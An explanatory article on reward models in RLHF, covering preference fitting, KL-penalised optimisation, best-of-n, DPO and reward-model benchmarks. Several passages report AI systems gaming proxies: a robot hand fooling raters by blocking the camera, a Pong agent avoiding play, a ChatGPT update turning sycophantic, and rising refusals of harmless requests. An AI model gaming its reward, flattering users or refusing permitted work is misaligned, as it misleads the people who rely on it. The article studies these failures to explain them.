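# Reward models as training targets for generative models, and what happens when they misrepresent human values

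## What is a reward model, and how is it used to fine-tune a generative model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output, such as a question and a draft answer, and returns a single numerical score. Developers train it to predict which of two outputs a person would choose. They then fine-tune a second network, the generator, which writes text or makes images, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out behaviours and makes the ones that score well more likely.

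*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its present form, in experiments on simulated robots and video games. Some behaviour, such as a good backflip, is easy to recognise but hard to specify. The researchers watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training a simulated one-legged robot. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. Across the paper's experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the network scored the rest.

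### From pretrained model to trained policy

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar.

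Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People, or now often other models, write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them. They keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference model, for comparison during later training.

The developers then sample two or more outputs for the same prompt and ask people which is better. Christiano and colleagues found that it is much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The developers fit the reward model to these choices. In the last stage, the generator is called the policy (a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt). It starts out identical to the reference model, produces answers to new prompts, and shifts towards answers that the reward model scores higher, without anyone needing to read them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human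 feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for the written examples, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final stage.

Training recipes have since grown longer, with many rounds and several kinds of reward. The recipe Lambert describes for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, uses problems with checkable answers for most of the reinforcement learning, and preference reward models at the end to refine the general-purpose model.

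### Fitting the score to comparisons

Write U(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives output y on prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(U(x, y) − U(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance of choosing y is 50%. If y scores higher by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, because the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

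Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(U(x, chosen) − U(x, rejected))

If the current scores put y ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose y and 1.31 when the person chose the other output. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model assigned to the output the person rejected. This is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so surprising choices move the scores most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The network is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a small one that produces a single number at the end of the text. Lambert notes that developers mostly pass through the data only once, because further passes lead to overfitting.

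Only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 100 to all of those scores would not change any predicted choice, so a score of 7.3 means nothing on its own. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its predictions on comparisons held back from training and by downstream results. The size of a difference reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer y, the best-fitting difference is about 1, whether y contains lifesaving advice that the other answer lacks or only has better punctuation.

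The Bradley-Terry model also simplifies how people behave. It implies that raters almost never err when one output is much better than the other, whereas real raters make mistakes at a fairly steady rate regardless of the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

### What the training maximises

Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The standard objective, averaged over prompts, is

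E[U(x, y)] − β·KL(policy, reference)

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of log(policy(y|x)/reference(y|x)), in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The penalty helps preserve abilities the model already has. It also keeps the policy near the kind of output that people compared, because the reward model's scores are extrapolations for outputs further away.

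The objective has an exact solution:

policy(y|x) = reference(y|x)·exp(λU(x, y)) / Z(x), with λ = 1/β

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, call it π* and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(policy, π*). The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when the policy equals π*. (Papers use the letters differently: Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write λ for the penalty's weight, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has β for its inverse.)

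The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a common one with probability 90% and score 0, and a rare one with probability 10% and score 2. At λ = 0 nothing changes. The rare answer rises to 45% at λ = 1, 86% at λ = 2, and more than 99.9% at λ = 5. So λ measures optimisation pressure, and the odds of the higher-scoring answer grow exponentially with it. At λ = 1 a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by 2.7, which is also the odds by which people prefer the better one. At λ = 10 the same gap multiplies them by about 22,000, whether it reflects a real preference or an error in the score.

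*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that the formula only reweights outputs the reference model could already produce. This limit is weak protection for language models, because they assign some tiny probability to practically every string of tokens, so a large enough score can make even a bizarre one likely. For an answer with a one-in-a-million chance, λ times its score advantage must reach about 14 to offset its low starting probability.

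The formula can also be solved for the score. Direct preference optimisation starts from this rearranged formula and trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *FestDPO* (2026) extends the derivation to generators that produce an output in a few steps.

### Ways of raising the score

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so developers approximate π*. The most common tools are policy-gradient algorithms, chiefly proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a complete answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm compares the score with a baseline. The update makes the answer's tokens more probable if the score is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. In PPO the baseline comes from an extra network that estimates the expected score,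 while GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score. Both algorithms limit how much a single update can change the probabilities. Developers subtract the KL penalty from the reward during training, often token by token.

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the generative model further. The reference model produces n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that choosing the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, worked better than using the version trained by reinforcement learning. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the top-scoring outputs, a technique called rejection sampling.

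Best-of-n moves the distribution of outputs too, and the cost in KL divergence has a simple formula. Rank all the reference model's outputs by score and let u, between 0 and 1, be an output's position in the ranking. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), and the divergence between that density and the flat one works out as

log n − (n − 1)/n

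Picking the best of four samples gives a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.6 nats, rising to 3.2 for 64 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, strong optimisation this way soon becomes impractical. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per answer. OpenAI had reached roughly that level with reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation before quality began to fall.

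*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when each output is so improbable that the n samples rarely repeat, which is usually true of long answers but not of answers to yes-or-no questions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound with a different proof that also covers continuous outputs such as images.

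Whether best-of-n is a fair stand-in for training matters for later experiments, because best-of-n takes much less compute to study. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* offers some evidence that it is. The experimenters drew 8,192 responses per prompt and reweighted them by the exponential formula. They measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model, treated as the truth, and found that it improved with the number of training comparisons by the same law as under best-of-n. However, that test concerns the ideal solution, and a real PPO run may stop well short of it or reach a different one.

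Image generators can be trained on a reward model more directly than text generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and an image reward model takes the picture and its caption and returns a score. Because pixel values are continuous, we can calculate how fast the score changes with each pixel and, by working back through the denoising steps, with each weight in the generator. Training can then adjust the weights in the direction that raises the score. This doesn't work directly for text because tokens are discrete, so policy-gradient methods have to estimate the direction from many scored samples. Calculating the direction saves a great deal of computation, but it also moves the generator straight towards whatever raises the score, including changes that a person wouldn't see as improvements.

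### The proxy and the thing it stands for

All these methods raise the proxy reward U, but developers want a high true reward V, which is how good the output really is by the standard the score stands for. As Razin and colleagues describe it, the assumption is that an unknown ground-truth reward underlies the comparisons, and the hope is that raising the proxy will raise it too. Goodhart's law is the standard warning against relying on that hope. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern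 a year later. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the mild form of the problem with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with skill, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates are seldom the best. In a more severe form, hard optimisation reaches cases unlike any in the data, where the correlation may no longer hold. With reward models, the result can be overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton set out to measure this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

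U and V can differ for three reasons. One is that the reward model predicts people's judgments incorrectly. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the beginning of training, when the agents still played badly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same volley went on forever. People would have rated this behavior poorly if they had still been asked for comparisons. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses this kind of error.

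More comparisons do little to correct a reward model when people themselves misjudge the output. In an example from OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it appeared to raters to be holding the object. A reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would still have rewarded the trick, and more such comparisons would have reinforced the error. The researchers had to improve the raters' judgments, so they drew thick lines in the scene to help them estimate depth.

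A single reward score also cannot represent everyone when people disagree. InstructGPT raters disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people" and not to human values in any broader sense. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats fitting a reward model as combining many annotators' choices into a single score, much as an election combines votes. Bradley-Terry treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion. Suppose 73 people in 100 always want the short answer and 27 always want the long one. The fitted reward gap is about 1, the same as if everyone mildly preferred the short answer. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the ideal policy at λ = 10 would give the long one about once in 22,000 times, even though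 the reward model fitted the data correctly and no rater made a mistake.

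## Why train against a learned score instead of on human examples?

Supervised fine-tuning already trains models to copy good human answers. Developers also train against a learned score, even though it can go wrong in several ways, partly because people can often judge work they could not produce. Most readers can tell which of two summaries is clearer, even if they would struggle to write either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this difference to search. Writing means finding, among a vast number of possible texts, one that meets many requirements, while judging only means assessing a text that already exists. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes factual gaps (recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it), computational gaps (checking a solution can be easier than finding one) and aesthetic gaps, where nobody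 can measure quality objectively. With a perfect checker, anyone could build a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one. Best-of-n does this with an imperfect checker, so it raises the expected quality of the output but does not guarantee the quality of any particular output.

As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the usual objective for training a model to copy human text does not distinguish an invented fact from an unexpected synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples in the data along with the good ones.

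Training against a learned score also saves human labour. Each additional human example takes someone's time to produce, but a reward model trained on human comparisons can score any number of outputs that nobody has read, using only computing time. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

Training against a reward model also lets the policy learn from its own outputs. During imitation, a model practises continuing text that people wrote. In use, it continues its own text, including any earlier mistakes, so it can end up in situations the examples never covered. Human examples also contain few of the mistakes a particular model tends to make. If a model habitually invents citations, imitating honest answers discourages the habit only indirectly. A reward model that gives low scores to answers with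 invented citations makes training reduce their probability directly.

### Summaries and InstructGPT

Stiennon and colleagues compared imitation with training against a learned score, using Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. They fine-tuned language models to imitate these summaries, collected 64,832 human comparisons, fitted a reward model and trained policies against it using PPO with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, and length explains about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the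 time. Although fine-tuned only on Reddit posts, that policy also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries.

The learned score also worked better than ROUGE, a standard hand-written formula that measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written reference. When the researchers used best-of-n to pick summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

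However, the budgets were unequal. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the team could not afford to collect a similar amount of high-quality written examples. The posters' summaries were also mediocre examples to copy. Labellers gave them the top mark for overall quality only 23% of the time, against 45% for the larger policy. Better examples might have closed some of the gap.

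Ouyang and colleagues had better examples, because contractors who had passed a screening test wrote demonstrations for the purpose. The team fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter model on these demonstrations alone, and InstructGPT, which was also trained against a reward model, won 73% of comparisons with it. Their best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt contained worked examples. The comparisons with GPT-3 are less relevant because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so they combine the benefit of the demonstrations with that of the reward model.

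Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences to those who had. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training against the reward model lowered performance on some standard benchmarks, but mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text reversed much of the drop. The amounts of data again differed, since the rankings covered more than twice as many prompts as the demonstrations.

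### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

These experiments compared human judgments with human examples. They don't show that the judgments have to pass through a reward model, because direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without one. The rearranged formula it starts from is

U(x, y) = β·log(policy(y|x)/reference(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives DPO's loss for each comparison:

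−log σ(β·log[policy(chosen)/reference(chosen)] − β·log[policy(rejected)/reference(rejected)])

Every policy therefore implies a score, and fitting the policy to comparisons amounts to fitting that score. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the two methods arrive at the same policy under idealised conditions. Both methods must optimise exactly, the policy and reward networks must be able to represent the same scores, and the policy network must be able to represent the best policy. Information theory seems to weaken the case for a reward model further, because processing a dataset cannot add information to it. Training a reward model can lose some of the information in the comparisons but cannot add any. Using the reward model to label new answers from the policy adds no new human judgment either.

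Yet the two-stage method did better in their experiments, which again used the Reddit summaries, with models from the open Pythia family. Both versions started from the same checkpoint and used the same comparisons and the same optimiser, DPO. For the "offline" version, the researchers trained directly on the human comparisons. For the "online" version, they drew 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, favoured the online version. After offline DPO, an online round also improved the policy more than a second pass over the human comparisons did.

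The team checked several explanations for why the online round helped. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, although it should have helped if extra samples merely made optimisation easier. Both versions used the same constraint to stay close to the reference model, so that could not explain the difference. The online round still helped when all the comparisons came from a single policy, so the reward models did not need unusually varied data. The usual argument from robotics, that a learner must see its own mistakes to practise recovering from them, is a poor fit for a language model because it cannot delete what it has written.

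Swamy and colleagues concluded that a good score is often simpler than a good policy, and therefore easier to learn from limited data. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to rank paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall above all others. A policy has to specify the right turn at every square, so learning it directly would require comparisons that determine all of those turns. Under this hypothesis, the reward model learns the simple rule and reinforcement learning then works out the turns. Reinforcement learning adds computation but no information, and it limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple score, whereas DPO has to search through all policies.

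If this is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where scoring is no simpler than generating. To test this, the researchers first cut the summaries to two words, which left little sequence to plan, and the online round improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They then used ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that also accounts for word order, as the true standard. Scoring by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. The online round brought no improvement on this task. On ordinary summaries, by contrast, the online advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points however much of the comparison data they used. The hypothesis predicts that the gap would close with unlimited data, so the available data must be far from enough to close it.

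The ROUGE-L test is weaker than it looks because the reward model cannot know what the reference summary for a new post contains. Its scores are therefore probably poor, and poor scores would fail to help under almost any theory. The two-word test avoids that problem, but such short summaries may leave less room for improvement. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals.

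A policy's implied scores usually rank answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one suggested reason, that the policy has to learn to generate answers as well as judge them. They trained a policy to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, most computer scientists believe, hard to find. On new networks, the policy's implied score ranked valid routes above invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. The same policy never generated a valid route, so it evidently learned to judge routes without learning to generate them.

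Razin and colleagues blame wording instead. A policy's implied score depends heavily on the particular tokens in an answer, so raising it for one answer may not raise it for a paraphrase. A reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which carries over better to paraphrases and translations. (When the subject changed to maths or code, implied scores did as well or better.)

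This weakens one argument for the simple-score hypothesis, but it strengthens the practical case for scoring what a policy generates. DPO's loss only measures how well the policy ranks pairs, and a policy can evidently rank almost perfectly while generating nothing useful. Google DeepMind researchers had already seen a milder version of this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), where offline training made policies better at classifying pairs and worse at generating answers, and online training did the reverse. However, a reward model would not have fixed the route-finding policy, because all the attempts available to score would have been failures.

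Whether training through a reward model works better than training directly on human preferences also depends on which network is weaker. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two-stage method with DPO, assuming unlimited data. When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the ideal policy, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. When the reward model is the inadequate network, DPO does at least as well and sometimes better. InstructGPT could fall into either case, since it used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. The small reward model saved computation, but it would have been a handicap if labellers' standards were too complex for it to learn.

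Shi and colleagues found a case that clearly favours reward models when data is limited. If the true reward depends on only k of d possible features, a reward model fitted to exploit this has an error of roughly k·log(d)/n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about a hundred times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

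### What fresh outputs add

In the experiments by Swamy and colleagues, people did not judge the policy's new outputs. When people or a trustworthy substitute do label new outputs, the theoretical benefit is much larger. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated rounds of DPO in which the current policy generates each new batch. Every round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the answers that matter. To reach an error of ε, a method limited to the starting policy's outputs can need on the order of 1/ε² units of data. With fresh batches, log(1/ε) units are enough, where a unit is larger the less the starting policy's outputs resemble the target's. For an error of 0.01, the two figures are 10,000 and 4.6, ignoring constants. However, the theorem assumes simplified policies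 and labels that always follow people's true preference probabilities. It therefore supports collecting new comparisons, but provides little evidence about relying on a reward model fitted once.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of DPO that differed only in the source of the training answers. The team, at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real users' prompts, and in every version the same fixed, open reward model chose the best and worst answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions. Training on answers that the starting model had written in advance raised this to 39.4%, and training on answers from the current version of the model raised it to 62.8%. Updating the model that wrote the answers only every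 ten steps worked almost as well, at 61.1%.

The same training made answers longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the researchers had to adjust for length when choosing a checkpoint. Accuracy on the maths benchmark Math500 also fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, although training on maths problems and the reward model together avoided this drop.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, reports the opposite ranking. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 on the paper's measure and held that gain, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 of the starting point. The paper's explanation is that the online policy keeps adapting to the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses the scores once, to build a fixed dataset. The reward model may also have been less reliable in some of the languages.

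Better reward models seem to help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write out their verdicts as text. Larger ones produced better policies, as judged by a gold reward model, even when the reward model was already bigger than the policy. This seems to conflict with the idea that a good score is simple. Swamy and colleagues had found no clear benefit from larger reward models when using best-of-n on summaries, so the benefit may depend on the task.

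The case for training against a learned score assumes that the score stays informative about the outputs that training produces. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved answers from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, yet the reward model was used to score a policy that was moving away from those models. In the summarisation experiments, the reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of pairs written by the trained policies, which was enough to be useful, while ROUGE had dropped to chance. But when Stiennon and colleagues optimised much harder against an earlier reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

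### Learned rewards in current training

Large developers may train a model on several scores at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on many signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The post gives no weights, but it says that the choice of signals and their weights shapes how the model behaves. In April 2025, an added signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the influence of the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

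Suppose the main signal and the ratings signal are added together, and a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 3 points higher on the ratings signal. The flattering answer gets the higher total score when the ratings signal has more than a third of the main signal's weight. Adding two signals that may each look useful alone can therefore favour an answer that scores worse on the main signal.

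A narrow reward signal can also have wide effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a surge in references to goblins and other creatures in GPT-5-series models to one reward signal, which the company later removed. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the signal was used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the references spread to other modes during training.

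Practice varies among openly documented models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning only on tasks that a program can check, partly to avoid a reward model's noise. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports running offline DPO after reinforcement learning. In the 70-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning cut the average chat answer from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then lengthened it to 495. Refusals of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones also rose sharply during the alignment stages.

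*Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps the classic final stage of training against a reward model. Its developers used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters instead of collecting new human labels, subtracted a length penalty from its score, and tracked the score on a separate set of prompts during training. They left out prompts with complicated instructions and agentic tasks because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met all the requirements.

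## How accurately does a reward model predict what people prefer?

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks the way people do. Random guessing gives 50%. When people disagree, no reward model can reach 100%, because a single set of scores cannot match two labellers who choose opposite answers.

The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and labellers who produced none of it agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of new people by splitting their labellers into five groups, training on the choices of four and predicting those of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The reward models therefore predicted a new labeller's choices nearly as well as another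 labeller's choices would have.

A reward model can agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other, by predicting the majority view. Suppose that on each comparison, 84% of labellers prefer the same answer. Two labellers picked at random then agree about 73% of the time, while a model that always sides with the majority matches a random labeller 84% of the time. If labellers are instead unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they still agree about 73% of the time, but no model can match a random labeller more often than that. InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have been close to the highest achievable accuracy or more than ten points below it.

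Some of the disagreement in the summarisation data was noise. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common choice of three labellers instead of one labeller's choice, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower agreement figure, about 63%, for Anthropic's widely used dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

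### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Many public benchmarks avoid this problem by testing whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. Scores on the best-known early benchmark, RewardBench, are now close to the maximum, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users. The reward model usually has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds only 25% of the time.

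The method for deciding which answer was right depended on the subject. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checked each answer. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. The researchers checked every maths item by hand. To test whether reward models notice off-topic answers, they had a language model alter each prompt slightly and used answers to the altered prompts as the wrong options. Another set contains prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, without strongly favouring red over green.

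The best reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 77.6% on maths and 66.3% on precise instructions. On average, models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

These scores measure correctness more than preference, and a reward model with a higher score can be worse at predicting what people prefer. Wang and colleagues list results for older reward models on both RewardBench 2 and a set of human preference pairs. Eurus-RM-7B scored higher than Starling-RM-34B on RewardBench 2 (58.1% against 45.5%) but was slightly worse at predicting human choices (59.6% against 62.8%).

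A good answer for one person may also be a bad one for another. For *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), language models wrote four answers to the same question in different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. In a set about armed robbery, one prompt is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation aimed at teenagers at a safety workshop. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets. The best of 24 reward models ranked 70% of pairs correctly and picked the right answer out of four only 49% of the time. The Skywork model that came first on RewardBench 2 ranked 68% of pairs correctly. Current reward models thus seem much better at recognising generally good answers than at recognising which answer suits a particular request, although people checked only a fifth of the RMGAP items.

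### Accuracy on outputs that training makes common

Accuracy is measured on a fixed set of pairs, but training changes which outputs the policy produces. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers contain an invented citation, and the reward model scores these answers 1 point higher than all the others, although people like them less. Only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain one answer of each kind, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. But at optimisation pressure λ = 5, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of an invented citation by 148, so the ideal policy would invent citations in 60% of its answers.

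*From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between a reward model's prediction quality on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's outputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds this source of error in terms of the reward model's error on its training data and a coefficient for how well those data cover the new policy's outputs. More comparisons of the same kind can reduce the training error, but improving coverage requires comparisons of outputs closer to the new policy's.

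*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs is a statistically inconsistent estimate for the updated policy. It need not converge on the best fit for the new outputs, however much of the old data it is trained on. In the paper, periodically refitting the reward model, with more weight on comparisons of outputs that the current policy is likely to write, improved results on summarisation and chat.

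Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low average error does not guarantee a good policy. In their construction, a policy does badly under the true reward V, and its outputs make up less than, say, 1% of the data. A proxy reward U equals V on all other outputs but gives this policy's outputs the highest possible score. U is exactly right on more than 99% of the data, so its average error is below 1% of the reward's range. But the bad policy is optimal under U because all its outputs get the highest score.

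Choosing the data more carefully does not solve the problem when there are many ways to do badly. If more than 100 bad policies have no outputs in common, the outputs of at least one must make up less than 1% of any dataset, and a language model can answer a question badly in far more than 100 ways. If the data cover every possible output, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. But the maximum allowed error shrinks with the probability of the rarest output, which is tiny for long texts.

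This proof shows that a reward model can have a low average error and still be dangerous, so a low average error does not guarantee safety. It does not establish how often real training produces such a model, and neural networks usually generalise better than a proxy designed to fail. The proof also assumes that training finds the proxy's optimum.

### Accuracy and the speed of learning

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still be a poor training target. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas policy-gradient updates depend on how far each score is from the baseline. If the outputs the policy is likely to produce all score about the same, the updates are tiny.

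For a prompt with three possible answers, a policy might produce a good answer about half the time, a mediocre one about half the time, and gibberish once in a million attempts.

| | Probability | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | about 50% | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mediocre answer | about 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0.0001% | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B wrongly ranks gibberish above the mediocre answer, so its accuracy is 67%. But almost all of A's score range separates gibberish from the other two answers, and the policy rarely writes gibberish. The score gap between the good and mediocre answers is 100 times larger under B, so the policy initially shifts towards the good answer about 100 times faster. With a KL penalty, more training would not make up for A's smaller gap. At λ = 10, the ideal policy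 gives the good answer only 52% of the time under A and almost always under B.

Razin and colleagues formalized this observation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores across outputs sampled from the policy, which is 0.000026 for A and 0.25 for B in the example. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

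A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning arbitrarily slow and a mostly inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model makes learning fast because it scores one good output much higher than everything else, even though it ranks the rest wrongly. The speed depends on how likely the policy already is to produce that good output. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output. A third theorem shows that the best reward model can differ between starting policies, because scores that vary widely across one policy's outputs may barely vary across another's.

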